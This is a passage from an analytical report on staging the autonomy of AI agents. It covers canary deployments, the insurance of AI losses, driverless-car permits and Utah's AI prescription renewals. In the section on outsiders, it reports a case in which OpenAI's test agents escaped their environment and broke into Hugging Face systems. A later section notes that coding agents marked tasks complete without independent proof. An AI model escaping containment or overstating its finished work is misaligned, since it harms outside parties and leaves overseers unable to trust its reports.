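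The records are also not fully independent. A gang that finds a trick at one shop will try it at the other nine, so ten bad payments may come from one fault. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* deals with related observations by treating all of one respondent's answers as a single cluster. A vendor could similarly group claims by shopper, but it can't easily group them by a trick it hasn't discovered. If all ten retailers adopt the new tier on the same day, they are all exposed to that trick at once, whereas starting with two would give the other eight some warning.

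### CrowdStrike's release without stages

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects computers against attacks. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). The update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024).

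CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But new detection rules didn't go through the same stages. The company delivered them separately, as configuration data, so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

The fault had been present since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of rule was defined with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the early rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never read it. On 19 July a rule required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. A checking tool had approved the file containing that rule because the tool also expected 21 inputs.

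CrowdStrike's review lists the four earlier successful releases among the company's reasons for trusting the one that failed. None of those four had used the faulty part of the program.

A canary deployment would have suited this fault well, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others needed manual repair (heise online, *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster*, 2025), and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows installations back online.

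The company now releases new detection rules through a canary and then to successively larger groups of machines, waiting at each step to collect data. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure, or lock their machines to a particular version of the rules. The software can also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch a machine to safe mode. Customers who delay updates also wait longer for protection against new attacks.

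A retailer could easily repeat CrowdStrike's mistake by testing each new model in a canary but editing the refund policy in the agent's prompt for all 20,000 daily claims at once. Google reports that new software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents, so the retailer should stage a prompt edit as carefully as a new model. It would also have to wait longer for a canary's result than CrowdStrike would have, because a wrong refund doesn't crash anything.

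## Who carries the risk of the first deployments

A canary makes the first loss smaller, but somebody still has to bear it. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 30,000 decisions without approval, which takes 30 days at 5% of traffic, and each harmful error costs $500. Having an employee approve a decision beforehand costs $0.50. The canary skips that step, but employees have to review every decision afterwards, which costs at least as much.

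| Over 30,000 decisions | Agent at the claimed limit, 1 in 10,000 | Agent ten times worse, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors expected | 3 | 30 |
| Cost of the errors | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Saved on approvals | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Spent on reviews | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Net cost of the trial | $1,500 | $15,000 |

If the agent handled all the traffic for the same 30 days, the errors would cost $30,000 or $300,000. The stopping rule should also end the worse trial after a few errors, so the retailer would lose the full $15,000 only if it learned of the errors too late to stop the trial.

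Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the agent is as good as claimed, and assumes that it is otherwise ten times worse. Its average loss is then 0.9 × $1,500 + 0.1 × $15,000, or $2,850. At 60% confidence, the average loss is $6,900. Anyone who takes over this risk will want to be paid at least the average loss, so the price depends on the same prior confidence that the retailer found hard to estimate.

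While the retailer loses money when the agent pays a thief, shoppers also lose money when the agent refuses their honest claims.

### What the first customer gets in return

The retailer saves nothing during the trial. If a careful review takes twice as long as an approval, the reviews cost $30,000, and the trial costs the retailer $16,500 even if the agent is as good as claimed. The vendor can show the record to other retailers, who can start with more confidence without having paid for the trial.

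A large retailer may still profit from going first. Once the agent handles all 20,000 daily claims, the retailer saves $10,000 a day on approvals and loses about $1,000 to errors and $200 to sampled audits. It recovers the $16,500 in two days. If it had skipped the trial and the agent were ten times worse than claimed, errors would cost $10,000 a day and cancel the saving on approvals.

A shop with 200 claims a day needs the same 30,000 decisions, because the number depends on what the trial has to show, not on the shop's size. Its trial would take 150 days even at full traffic, and the shop would then need more than six months of savings to recover the cost. The shop has good reason to wait for somebody else's record, even though that record would only partly apply to its own claims.

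### Sharing the cost

The vendor can deploy its product in its own business first, as Anthropic and CrowdStrike do. It then bears the harm from early mistakes and has a strong reason to fix them. But a vendor of refund agents can usually test only on its staff, who have little reason to cheat the agent.

Volunteers can go next, like CrowdStrike's early adopters. The retailer could let shoppers choose between an immediate decision by the agent and an employee's decision the next day. Shoppers who chose the agent would have agreed to the risk. But thieves would be especially eager to choose it and cautious shoppers would avoid it, so its record with volunteers wouldn't reliably predict its performance with other shoppers. A company that volunteers also can't consent on behalf of its customers.

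The vendor could instead give the first customer a discount of $2,850. That would cover the average loss, but the retailer would still be $12,150 short if the agent turned out to be ten times worse. Payment by result transfers even less risk to the vendor. If the vendor earns $0.20 for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one, a $500 error costs it $0.20. If the contract counts a decision as correct when nobody complains, the vendor also earns its fee when an honest shopper gives up instead of disputing a wrong decision.

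An indemnity, in which the vendor promises to repay the customer's losses, can move much more of the risk. The reinsurer Munich Re backs such promises through a product called aiSure. In an example from Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor guarantees that its model will catch every fraudulent transaction, and Munich Re pays for the losses from any it misses. The retailer could also use the price of a similar guarantee for the refund agent to judge how confident the vendor is. A vendor that believes its claim expects to pay out $1,500. Leaving aside profit and overheads, a vendor that charges $6,900 is allowing for a 40% chance that the agent is ten times worse than claimed.

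The retailer would probably still bear errors that nobody notices, losses above any cap, and faults in its own settings. Even if its insured losses were repaid, it would still need a trial to learn how often the agent harms shoppers. Munich Re presents the guarantee as a way to avoid long trials, or proofs of concept (POCs), asking "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" But it estimates a model's future errors from its past performance, and an agent that has never acted alone has none at that tier.

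In a public sandbox, a regulator relaxes a rule so that a company can run a limited, supervised trial, but somebody still has to pay for any harm. Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in a Utah state programme, has a malpractice policy for the AI.

### Insurers have the same problem

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses. To get those records for AI agents acting alone, they first have to insure some, at a price they can't yet calculate. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members' opinions on AI risks "in the absence of market underwriting and claims data". A year later, Allianz's *AI Risk* reported that still only a few AI losses had been clearly confirmed. It added that AI probably contributes to many other losses where nobody can prove it, so existing claims may understate the risk.

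For the refund trial, an insurer might know only that the expected loss is between $1,500 and $15,000. If it bases the premium on the higher figure, few retailers will buy the policy and the insurer will collect few records. A premium based on the lower figure may attract the retailers who trust their agents least.

Some insurers use tests to fill the gap. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says it was the first company to go live with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents. Its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, and the company says such tests give insurers the risk profiles they need. Its announcement doesn't name the insurer or state the policy's limits and exclusions. Even if the agents had passed every test, the result would support only the claim that they fail fewer than about 1 in 1,900 such tests. An insurer would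 also need to know how often real callers create the situations tested.

Selling many policies doesn't necessarily spread the risk either. Suppose 100 retailers run the same refund trial with the same agent, and the insurer is 90% confident that the agent is good. The insurer's expected total loss is $285,000, but it will pay about $150,000 if the agent is good and all the trials go well, or about $1.5 million if the agent is bad and they all go badly. If each retailer had used a different, unrelated agent, the total would probably have been close to $285,000.

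In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) argues that insurers can't wait for a full loss record. Cyber insurers began without one and relied on scenarios, inspections of customers' controls, and reinsurance. Zhu would price an agent's coverage mainly by what the agent may do without approval, since the same model is riskier in a payment system than in a supervised drafting tool. Zhu also suggests that, while data are sparse, insurers share premiums and losses with reinsurers and limit their total exposure to any one model or supplier. Starting with small coverage limits and raising them as claims data accumulate would be similar to a canary deployment.

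Zhu also wants insurers to record AI losses by cause from the start. Otherwise, claims will be filed under general categories such as cyber, and the next insurer will have no better data. He warns that customers may monitor their agents less carefully once they have cover. In the refund trial, full cover would remove much of the retailer's financial reason to pay for reviews, and without reviews the retailer would have no evidence. The insurer could require the review log before paying a claim, which fits Zhu's proposal to make logs, approval records and version histories part of the insurance contract.

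### What current policies cover

The type of policy matters as much as the price. General liability insurance pays mainly for injury and property damage, so it wouldn't cover a refund sent to a thief. Cyber insurance usually pays only after a security breach or a similar event. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which a vendor would buy, covers clients' losses from faulty technology, but Zhu finds it unclear how far such policies cover AI errors they don't mention.

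| Policy | What triggers a payment | What it may leave uncovered in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury | Money lost through a wrong refund |
| Cyber | A breach or similar security event | A wrong decision when nobody has broken in |
| Technology errors and omissions | A client's loss from a faulty product or service | AI errors, if the wording is vague or excludes them |
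| Performance guarantee | The agent misses an agreed threshold | Losses that the agreed measurements miss |
| Specialist AI liability | A claim that an AI error caused damage | Harm to shoppers who never make a claim |

Insurers are also excluding AI from some ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for 2026. The broadest, reprinted in PropertyCasualty360 (2025), removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) defines this to include any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which would include the refund agent. The exclusion would matter little for wrong refunds, which the policy wouldn't have covered anyway, but much more for a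 company whose agent controls machinery.

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing only allows an insurer to use the wording. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the exclusions. Someone who helped write the ISO exclusions told the magazine that without them, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all.

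An exclusion written by the insurer Berkley is a more direct problem for vendors. It is designed for errors-and-omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies, and excludes any use or development of AI. A vendor could therefore promise to repay its customers and then find that its own policy doesn't cover those payments.

Other insurers are adding cover for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* describes a version for AI vendors with an initial limit of 15 million dollars or euros. This version leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies. Munich Re says its cover suits frequent errors that each cost little, so it fits the retailer's $500 errors better than its serious ones.

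From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy is meant to cover losses when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. It could cover misdirected transactions. Once the retailer lets its agent pay refunds without approval, a wrong payment no longer breaks an approval rule, so the retailer would probably have to claim for inaccurate output instead.

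Raising the tier can therefore affect the insurance cover as well as the risk. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. It suggests asking whether a policy covers the more autonomous system a company may deploy before the policy expires. The retailer should get the insurer's answer in writing before the canary starts, and ask again when the vendor replaces the model.

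### People who never agreed to the risk

Shoppers aren't party to any of these arrangements, including the vendor's guarantee and the retailer's insurance policy, and few of them would sue over a $60 kettle.

Testing before release can also put outsiders at risk. In 2026, some AI laboratories' tests reached outside organisations. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It says a victim's own cyber policy may pay in such a case, because these policies typically cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. The operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover its liability, and its errors-and-omissions policy will generally require a wrongful act by the operator. The outside company may therefore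 have to claim on its own insurance for a test it knew nothing about. A mock shop is safe for outsiders only if the agent can't leave it, so the retailer should keep real payment credentials and open internet access out of it.

Waiting can also harm people who have no say in the decision. Templeton makes this argument about driverless cars in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*. He assumes that the cars improve mainly by driving on real roads, and that starting a year later delays their widespread use by about a year. By his figures, human drivers would cause 12,500 deaths over a trillion miles, and mature driverless cars would cause 2,000. If people drive a trillion miles in a year, a year's delay would lead to 10,500 more deaths. Early cars 80 times more dangerous than human drivers would kill 100 people in their first 100 million miles.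 On a strict count of lives, those 100 deaths would be justified if deploying the early cars brought the safer ones forward by four days.

Templeton doesn't recommend going that far. He calls for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", which means avoiding needless risk and taking special care with people outside the car. He also accepts that if driverless cars never become safer than human drivers, the early deaths will have achieved nothing. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars* he concedes that road tests put the public at risk, and suggests that a test car and its safety driver together should be no more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

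Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to adding up lives in this way. A company that exposes today's road users to extra danger to make tomorrow's safer transfers risk from one group to another, which they call ethically controversial. The people at risk now may not be the ones who benefit. Koopman and Widen also ask how much to discount a future benefit that may never arrive.

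That discount can reverse Templeton's result. By his figures, bringing mature cars forward by a month saves 875 lives. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the cars will ever become that safe, the expected saving is about 88 lives, fewer than the 100 early deaths. Both sides therefore need to estimate how likely the technology is to succeed and how much time the risky tests would save. Templeton assumes that real driving speeds up improvement, but engineers may learn little from a particular dangerous test that they couldn't learn from a safer one.

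In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that even a guaranteed drop in total road deaths isn't enough to justify deploying driverless cars. A lower total is only one of several conditions, and another is that the cars don't substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. He illustrates this with a case he doesn't expect to happen, in which driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children on school crossings. Once a system meets all the conditions, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

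The case for speed is much weaker for refunds. Waiting another month might cost the retailer more than $250,000 in savings, but nobody would die from the delay, and shoppers would gain little from an earlier start beyond quicker decisions. The retailer therefore can't use Templeton's argument to justify leaving shoppers with losses. But it can repair most of those losses, which a car maker can't do after a death. During the canary, an employee reviews each decision, so the retailer can pay a wrongly refused shopper the next day. The retailer could also make it easy for shoppers to ask for a person, which would help when the reviewer misses a wrong refusal.

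Koopman's condition about identifiable groups is harder to check. The agent might make fewer errors overall but more often refuse honest claims from people who write poor English. If they make 5% of the claims, a trial of 30,000 decisions includes only 1,500 of theirs. Even with no harmful errors among those, the retailer could conclude only that the rate for that group is below 1 in 500. Adding more of their claims to the trial would expose them to more of the risk. To learn more without exposing them, the retailer could run the agent on their past claims or have employees recheck more of the agent's shadow decisions on their claims.

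## Raising, holding and withdrawing a tier

A canary ends with one of four decisions. The retailer can raise the tier, letting the agent handle more claims or larger refunds alone. It can extend the canary at the same share to collect more evidence. It can hold the tier, freezing the agent's limits until somebody resolves a doubt. Or it can withdraw the tier, so employees approve every decision again.

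| Decision | Evidence for it in the refund trial |
|---|---|
| Raise | The safety score has reached 20, the decisions behind it are past the 45 days for disputes, and no grave error has occurred |
| Extend | Neither score has reached 20, the version is unchanged, and reviewers are catching planted errors |
| Hold | The error count looks fine, but something it depends on doesn't, for example because reviewers are missing most planted errors |
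| Withdraw | The danger score has reached 20, the agent has paid an account thief, or the vendor has concealed an error |

Extending a canary helps only if the retailer has too few decisions to judge the AI. If reviewers are missing errors, another 10,000 decisions will look as clean as the last 10,000, so the retailer should hold the tier and fix the reviews.

Raising a tier should require stronger evidence than withdrawing one, because stopping a good agent during the canary harms the retailer much less than sending all its traffic to a bad one. The confidence horizon can help set the size of the raise, which should leave the retailer with enough employees to take the work back.

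### What one mishap does to confidence

Suppose the retailer is initially 90% confident that its agent's error rate is at the limit of 1 harmful error in 10,000 decisions, and assumes that the rate is otherwise ten times higher. The odds that the agent is at the limit are then 9 to 1. Each harmful error divides these odds by 10, because it is ten times as likely at the higher rate. Each decision without a harmful error multiplies them by about e^0.0009.

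| When the first harmful error occurs | Confidence just before | Confidence just after |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 decisions | 91% | 50% |
| After 1,000 decisions | 96% | 69% |
| After 3,000 decisions | 99% | 93% |

One error cancels the effect of about 2,560 clean decisions. An early error should therefore worry the retailer much more than a late one, but neither proves that the agent is bad. The last row makes the agent look better than it should, because the calculation considers only one kind of bad agent. An agent with an error rate just twice the limit would produce a similar record.

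A grave error lowers confidence far more. Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the agent makes one grave error in a million decisions, and assigns the other 10% to the worst case from the earlier calculation, one in 13,500. After 5,000 clean decisions, the retailer's confidence rises to 93%. If the agent then pays an account thief, confidence falls to 15%, and the agent would need about 54,000 more clean decisions to bring it back to 90%.

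In practice the vendor will repair the agent instead of waiting. The repair doesn't restore the retailer's earlier 93% confidence, because the theft has shown that this is probably one of the faulty agents, and it may have other faults. If half of the faulty agents at this point have a second, equally serious fault, and one repair in ten creates a new one, the retailer's confidence in the repaired agent is (15% + half of 85%) × 90%, or about 52%. The repaired agent also has no operating record of its own.

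The theft also counts against the tests that produced the original 90%, since they missed it. The retailer should add the case to its replay file and look for others like it before choosing a new starting figure. If the vendor fixes the problem by changing only the separate program that holds suspicious payments, the agent's own count of ordinary errors still mostly applies.

### California's permit steps

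Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a public authority raising and withdrawing autonomy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that require manufacturers to move through the tiers in order. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the mileage for each testing phase.

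| Step | Who supervises | Test miles before the next step, light vehicles | Test miles before the next step, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person in the car, ready to take over | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Commercial deployment | Nobody in the car | – | – |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each stage, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Heavy vehicles must drive at least 200,000 of their million test miles in California. To run robotaxis, a company must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

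The mileage is too small to prove much about safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the places where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car exactly that safe would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash, and a car ten times worse would have a 15% chance. The driverless phase can therefore expose a very bad car, but showing that a car is no worse than human drivers would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the same test for deaths would take 275 million miles without a death.

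The DMV relies on a safety case for the rest, much as the FAA relied on engineering evidence for the Boeing 777. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will judge its substance, using outside experts if it chooses. Before allowing commercial service, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. The manufacturer must also show that it can pay damages, through insurance, its own funds or a surety bond.

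The rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size, where it operates, how fast it drives and in what weather, without withdrawing its permit. The DMV can revoke the permit if the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard. To detect problems, it collects reports of system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. A manufacturer has 72 hours to respond when a police officer issues a notice of a traffic violation.

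Covington adds that seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, require a modified permit, more test miles and a new review of the safety case. A company with a permit for weekdays, for example, must get it modified before driving at weekends. The rules may change, because the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court.

### Why miles with a safety driver say little about the car

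Miles driven with a safety driver measure the car and the driver together, just as the retailer's approval log measures the agent and the employee together. Suppose car A makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles. The frequent errors keep its driver alert, and the driver catches 999 in 1,000 of them, so the pair crashes once in a million miles. Car B makes a dangerous error every 20,000 miles, but its driver has grown used to the car making few errors and catches 19 in 20, so that pair crashes once in 400,000 miles.

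A looks more than twice as safe as B in the supervised record, but without their drivers, A would crash 20 times as often as B. Supervision can become less reliable as a car improves, so a better car may have a worse test record for a while, and a good record may mostly reflect an attentive driver.

The log of takeovers is more useful than the crash count because it shows where the driver didn't trust the car. But it doesn't show whether the driver needed to step in. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done next, though the result is only as accurate as the simulation. The driverless phase is therefore the more informative half of California's 100,000 miles.

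### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after several incidents, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed. This partial withdrawal left Cruise with 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment with immediate effect. It said that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had initially shown it footage that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

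Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step. The company then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car's behaviour after the impact justified the suspension, because it showed that the car could move off with a person underneath. That would be unacceptable in any safety case, whatever the mileage. The crash count alone wouldn't have been enough. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, a presentation dated the day of the suspension, put each company's experience in San Francisco at about 5 million miles. By Waymo's estimate for the city, human drivers would have had about 34 injury crashes over that distance, so a single crash is weak evidence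 about the rate.

The dispute over the footage also made the rest of the evidence less credible, because a certifier can count incident-free miles only if it trusts the operator to report incidents. The retailer relies on its vendor's reports in the same way, so one concealed bad refund, even one of only $60, should be enough to stop the canary.

Koopman advised cities to demand auditable reports and to expect no deaths for several years. Stopping after any death is a sensible rule for a small fleet. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet has about a 5% chance of a death in its first 5 million miles, so a death that early would be strong evidence of a problem. But even a safe fleet will eventually have a death, so the rule should be tied to miles instead of years.

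### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
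| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even for the most serious crashes, of which Waymo had only three, its rate is about 85% below the human rate after allowing for the uncertainty in that count.

The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo states itself. It covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities that get little snow. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human figure upwards, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. It doesn't publish deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The cars can also request information from a remote employee, so the record reflects the cars' performance with that support.

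An independent study gives similar results for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers had to remove duplicate reports and minor scrapes. They also excluded the 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes that happened under human supervision, which left 64.

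The results varied widely by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there over its longer period. The two figures measure different things and give very different impressions of the city's record, so a claim about driverless cars has to specify the kind of harm, as the retailer's claim does.

Tesla has raised its tier with much less public evidence. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it added a few cars with no supervisor inside and said their share would grow. This resembles a canary deployment. But American companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS says only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without mileage, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate, so they can't judge whether a company's safety record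 justifies a larger share of unsupervised cars.

### What a new version does to old evidence

Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware releases, because dividing them would leave too few to assess each release. Human drivers would have about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, so a release no safer than they are would still have a 12% chance of driving that far without one. Pooling could also hide a bad release. If one had injury crashes at ten times Waymo's usual rate for a million miles, it would add only about six to the pooled total of 183.

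The company tests each candidate against fixed criteria before release, and uses the crash data as a later check on whether that process works. It doesn't claim that this record proves a new release safe. The pooled record is good evidence for the process as long as the process stays the same and the next release resembles the earlier ones. CrowdStrike's faulty update differed from its earlier releases.

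A better version cannot simply inherit the old one's record. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) found that an assessor who starts from their beliefs about the old system and then adds the new one's clean record will be too optimistic, even if they are certain that the new system is more reliable.

An invented case shows why. The retailer thinks its old agent's rate of harmful errors is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 decisions or 1 in 1,000. The new version's rate is never higher than the old one's, and it makes 5,000 decisions without a harmful error.

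| If the old agent was bad, the new version's error rate is | Chance of 5,000 clean decisions from such an agent | Chance that the new version is over the limit, after those decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Improved to 1 in 5,000 | 37% | 28% |

In the second row, the vendor has removed most of the errors, but the agent is still at twice the limit. This makes the remaining fault harder to notice, so the same clean run is much less reassuring. A retailer that reused its old beliefs would think the risk was 0.7% when it could be 28%.

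### When the evidence expires before it is enough

Models change before most canaries can finish. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change three times during the retailer's 150-day canary at 1% of traffic. After seven weeks the retailer would have 9,800 decisions, which could support a limit of only about 1 in 3,300.

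Giving the agent a larger share of traffic doesn't solve this. To finish within seven weeks and still wait 45 days for disputes, the retailer would have to collect all 30,000 decisions in four days. That would require giving the agent 37.5% of its traffic, which is too much for a small trial.

The retailer doesn't have to switch to the leading model. A new model from another company doesn't change the retailer's agent, and the old model may be good enough for dealing with broken kettles. The pressure to switch comes from vendors, who want to sell the newest model and who eventually stop supporting the old one.

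| Remedy | What the retailer keeps | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | The whole record | Later improvements | Thieves keep learning, and the vendor may retire the model |
| Show that the new version is no worse | Most of the old claim | About 15 days and 125 hours of review | Misses what happens after a decision takes effect |
| Repeat the canary | Only the starting confidence | About 75 days at 5% of traffic | Another version may arrive first |

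Freezing only works if the contract lets the retailer choose when to upgrade. The freeze should cover the prompt and tools as well as the model, and the retailer still has to watch for changes in its customers.

To show that a new version is no worse, the retailer can run both versions in shadow mode on the same claims. The new version's error rate can't exceed the old one's rate plus the rate of errors that only the new one makes. Those errors can occur only where the two disagree, so employees need to check only those claims. In 15 days the retailer can compare the versions on 300,000 claims. If they disagree on 0.5%, employees have 1,500 claims to check, which takes 125 hours at five minutes each.

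If none of those cases contains a harmful error that only the new version made, the retailer can be 95% confident that such errors occur in at most 1 in 100,000 decisions. Adding this to the old version's limit of 1 in 10,000 gives the new version a limit of 1.1 in 10,000, and the retailer can be at least 90% confident that both limits in the sum hold. A forged photograph that fools both versions doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the old version's trial already covered that kind of error. But the comparison still has shadow mode's other blind spots, such as how thieves will react to the new version.

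The retailer's best choice is probably to combine the remedies and upgrade rarely. It could skip most new models, compare the one it wants with the old one in shadow mode, and then repeat the canary while the old version keeps its tier for other claims. With an upgrade every six months and a 75-day canary, each version would still run for more than three months after completing its trial. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the retailer could return to approval until it has at least run the shadow comparison.

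### Demoting an agent automatically

A tier also needs a rule for withdrawing it after the canary ends, when fewer people are watching. *Soei* proposes that a coding agent should earn each level on a particular class of task by meeting set measures, and lose it automatically when one of them gets worse. The evidence can come from live work or from replaying old tasks after a model upgrade. At the highest level, where the agent merges and deploys code unattended, each piece of work would also need a signed record of where it came from.

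One measure is the share of tasks marked complete that have independent proof, such as a test run after the last edit. The proposed minimum for running several agents without step-by-step approval is 95%. In 45 real working sessions, the share was 42%, so those agents would not have qualified.

These gates are still only a design. The prototype in *Soei* only observes, and it records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test still counts as proof. The sessions all came from one developer using one product, so the 42% is a reason to measure the same thing elsewhere but not a benchmark for other teams.

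An automatic demotion rule needs a threshold that ordinary bad luck will rarely cross. At full volume, an agent at the retailer's limit makes two harmful errors a day on average. If the rule demotes it after five in one day, an acceptable agent will lose its tier about every 19 days. With a threshold of ten, this would happen less than once in 50 years, and the rule would still have a 99.5% chance of catching an agent that makes ten times as many errors on the first day.

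Those odds assume that somebody sees every error. With sampled audits alone, the ten-a-day rule would almost never take effect. The retailer has to base the threshold on the errors its auditors find, or keep reviewing more decisions than the sampled-audit tier suggests. Disputed payments can be a second trigger, but they arrive late.

It makes sense to limit an agent's use when it returns after any withdrawal, because the repaired system has to build a new record. In July 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model that works on long tasks, and later restored it for limited use. The refund agent could return with 1% of claims and refunds under $50. The error that caused the withdrawal would be added to the tests, and the count of clean decisions would restart from zero.

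## Two rollouts examined: prescription renewals in Utah and automatic approval in Claude Code

In 2026 two organisations took the step the retailer is considering. Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, with a physician checking every renewal at first. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether the agent's riskier actions go ahead. For each rollout, this section examines what the operator claimed, what anyone knew beforehand, who went first, what the gates were, and what the data support.

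### What Utah allowed

Technically, American law doesn't let an AI program handle prescriptions. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the legal requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of an existing prescription and answers the AI's questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The system also looks up the patient's pharmacy records, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can renew only drugs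 on a list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances, and it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), officials said they aimed to show that safe, well-regulated AI can help patients keep taking their medicines, prevent hospital visits and reduce spending. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Neither public claim included a specific kind of harm or a maximum acceptable rate, so the state had no number to test. In the agreement, the state grants temporary relief from certain rules and says explicitly that it doesn't endorse the technology.

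### Prior evidence from urgent care

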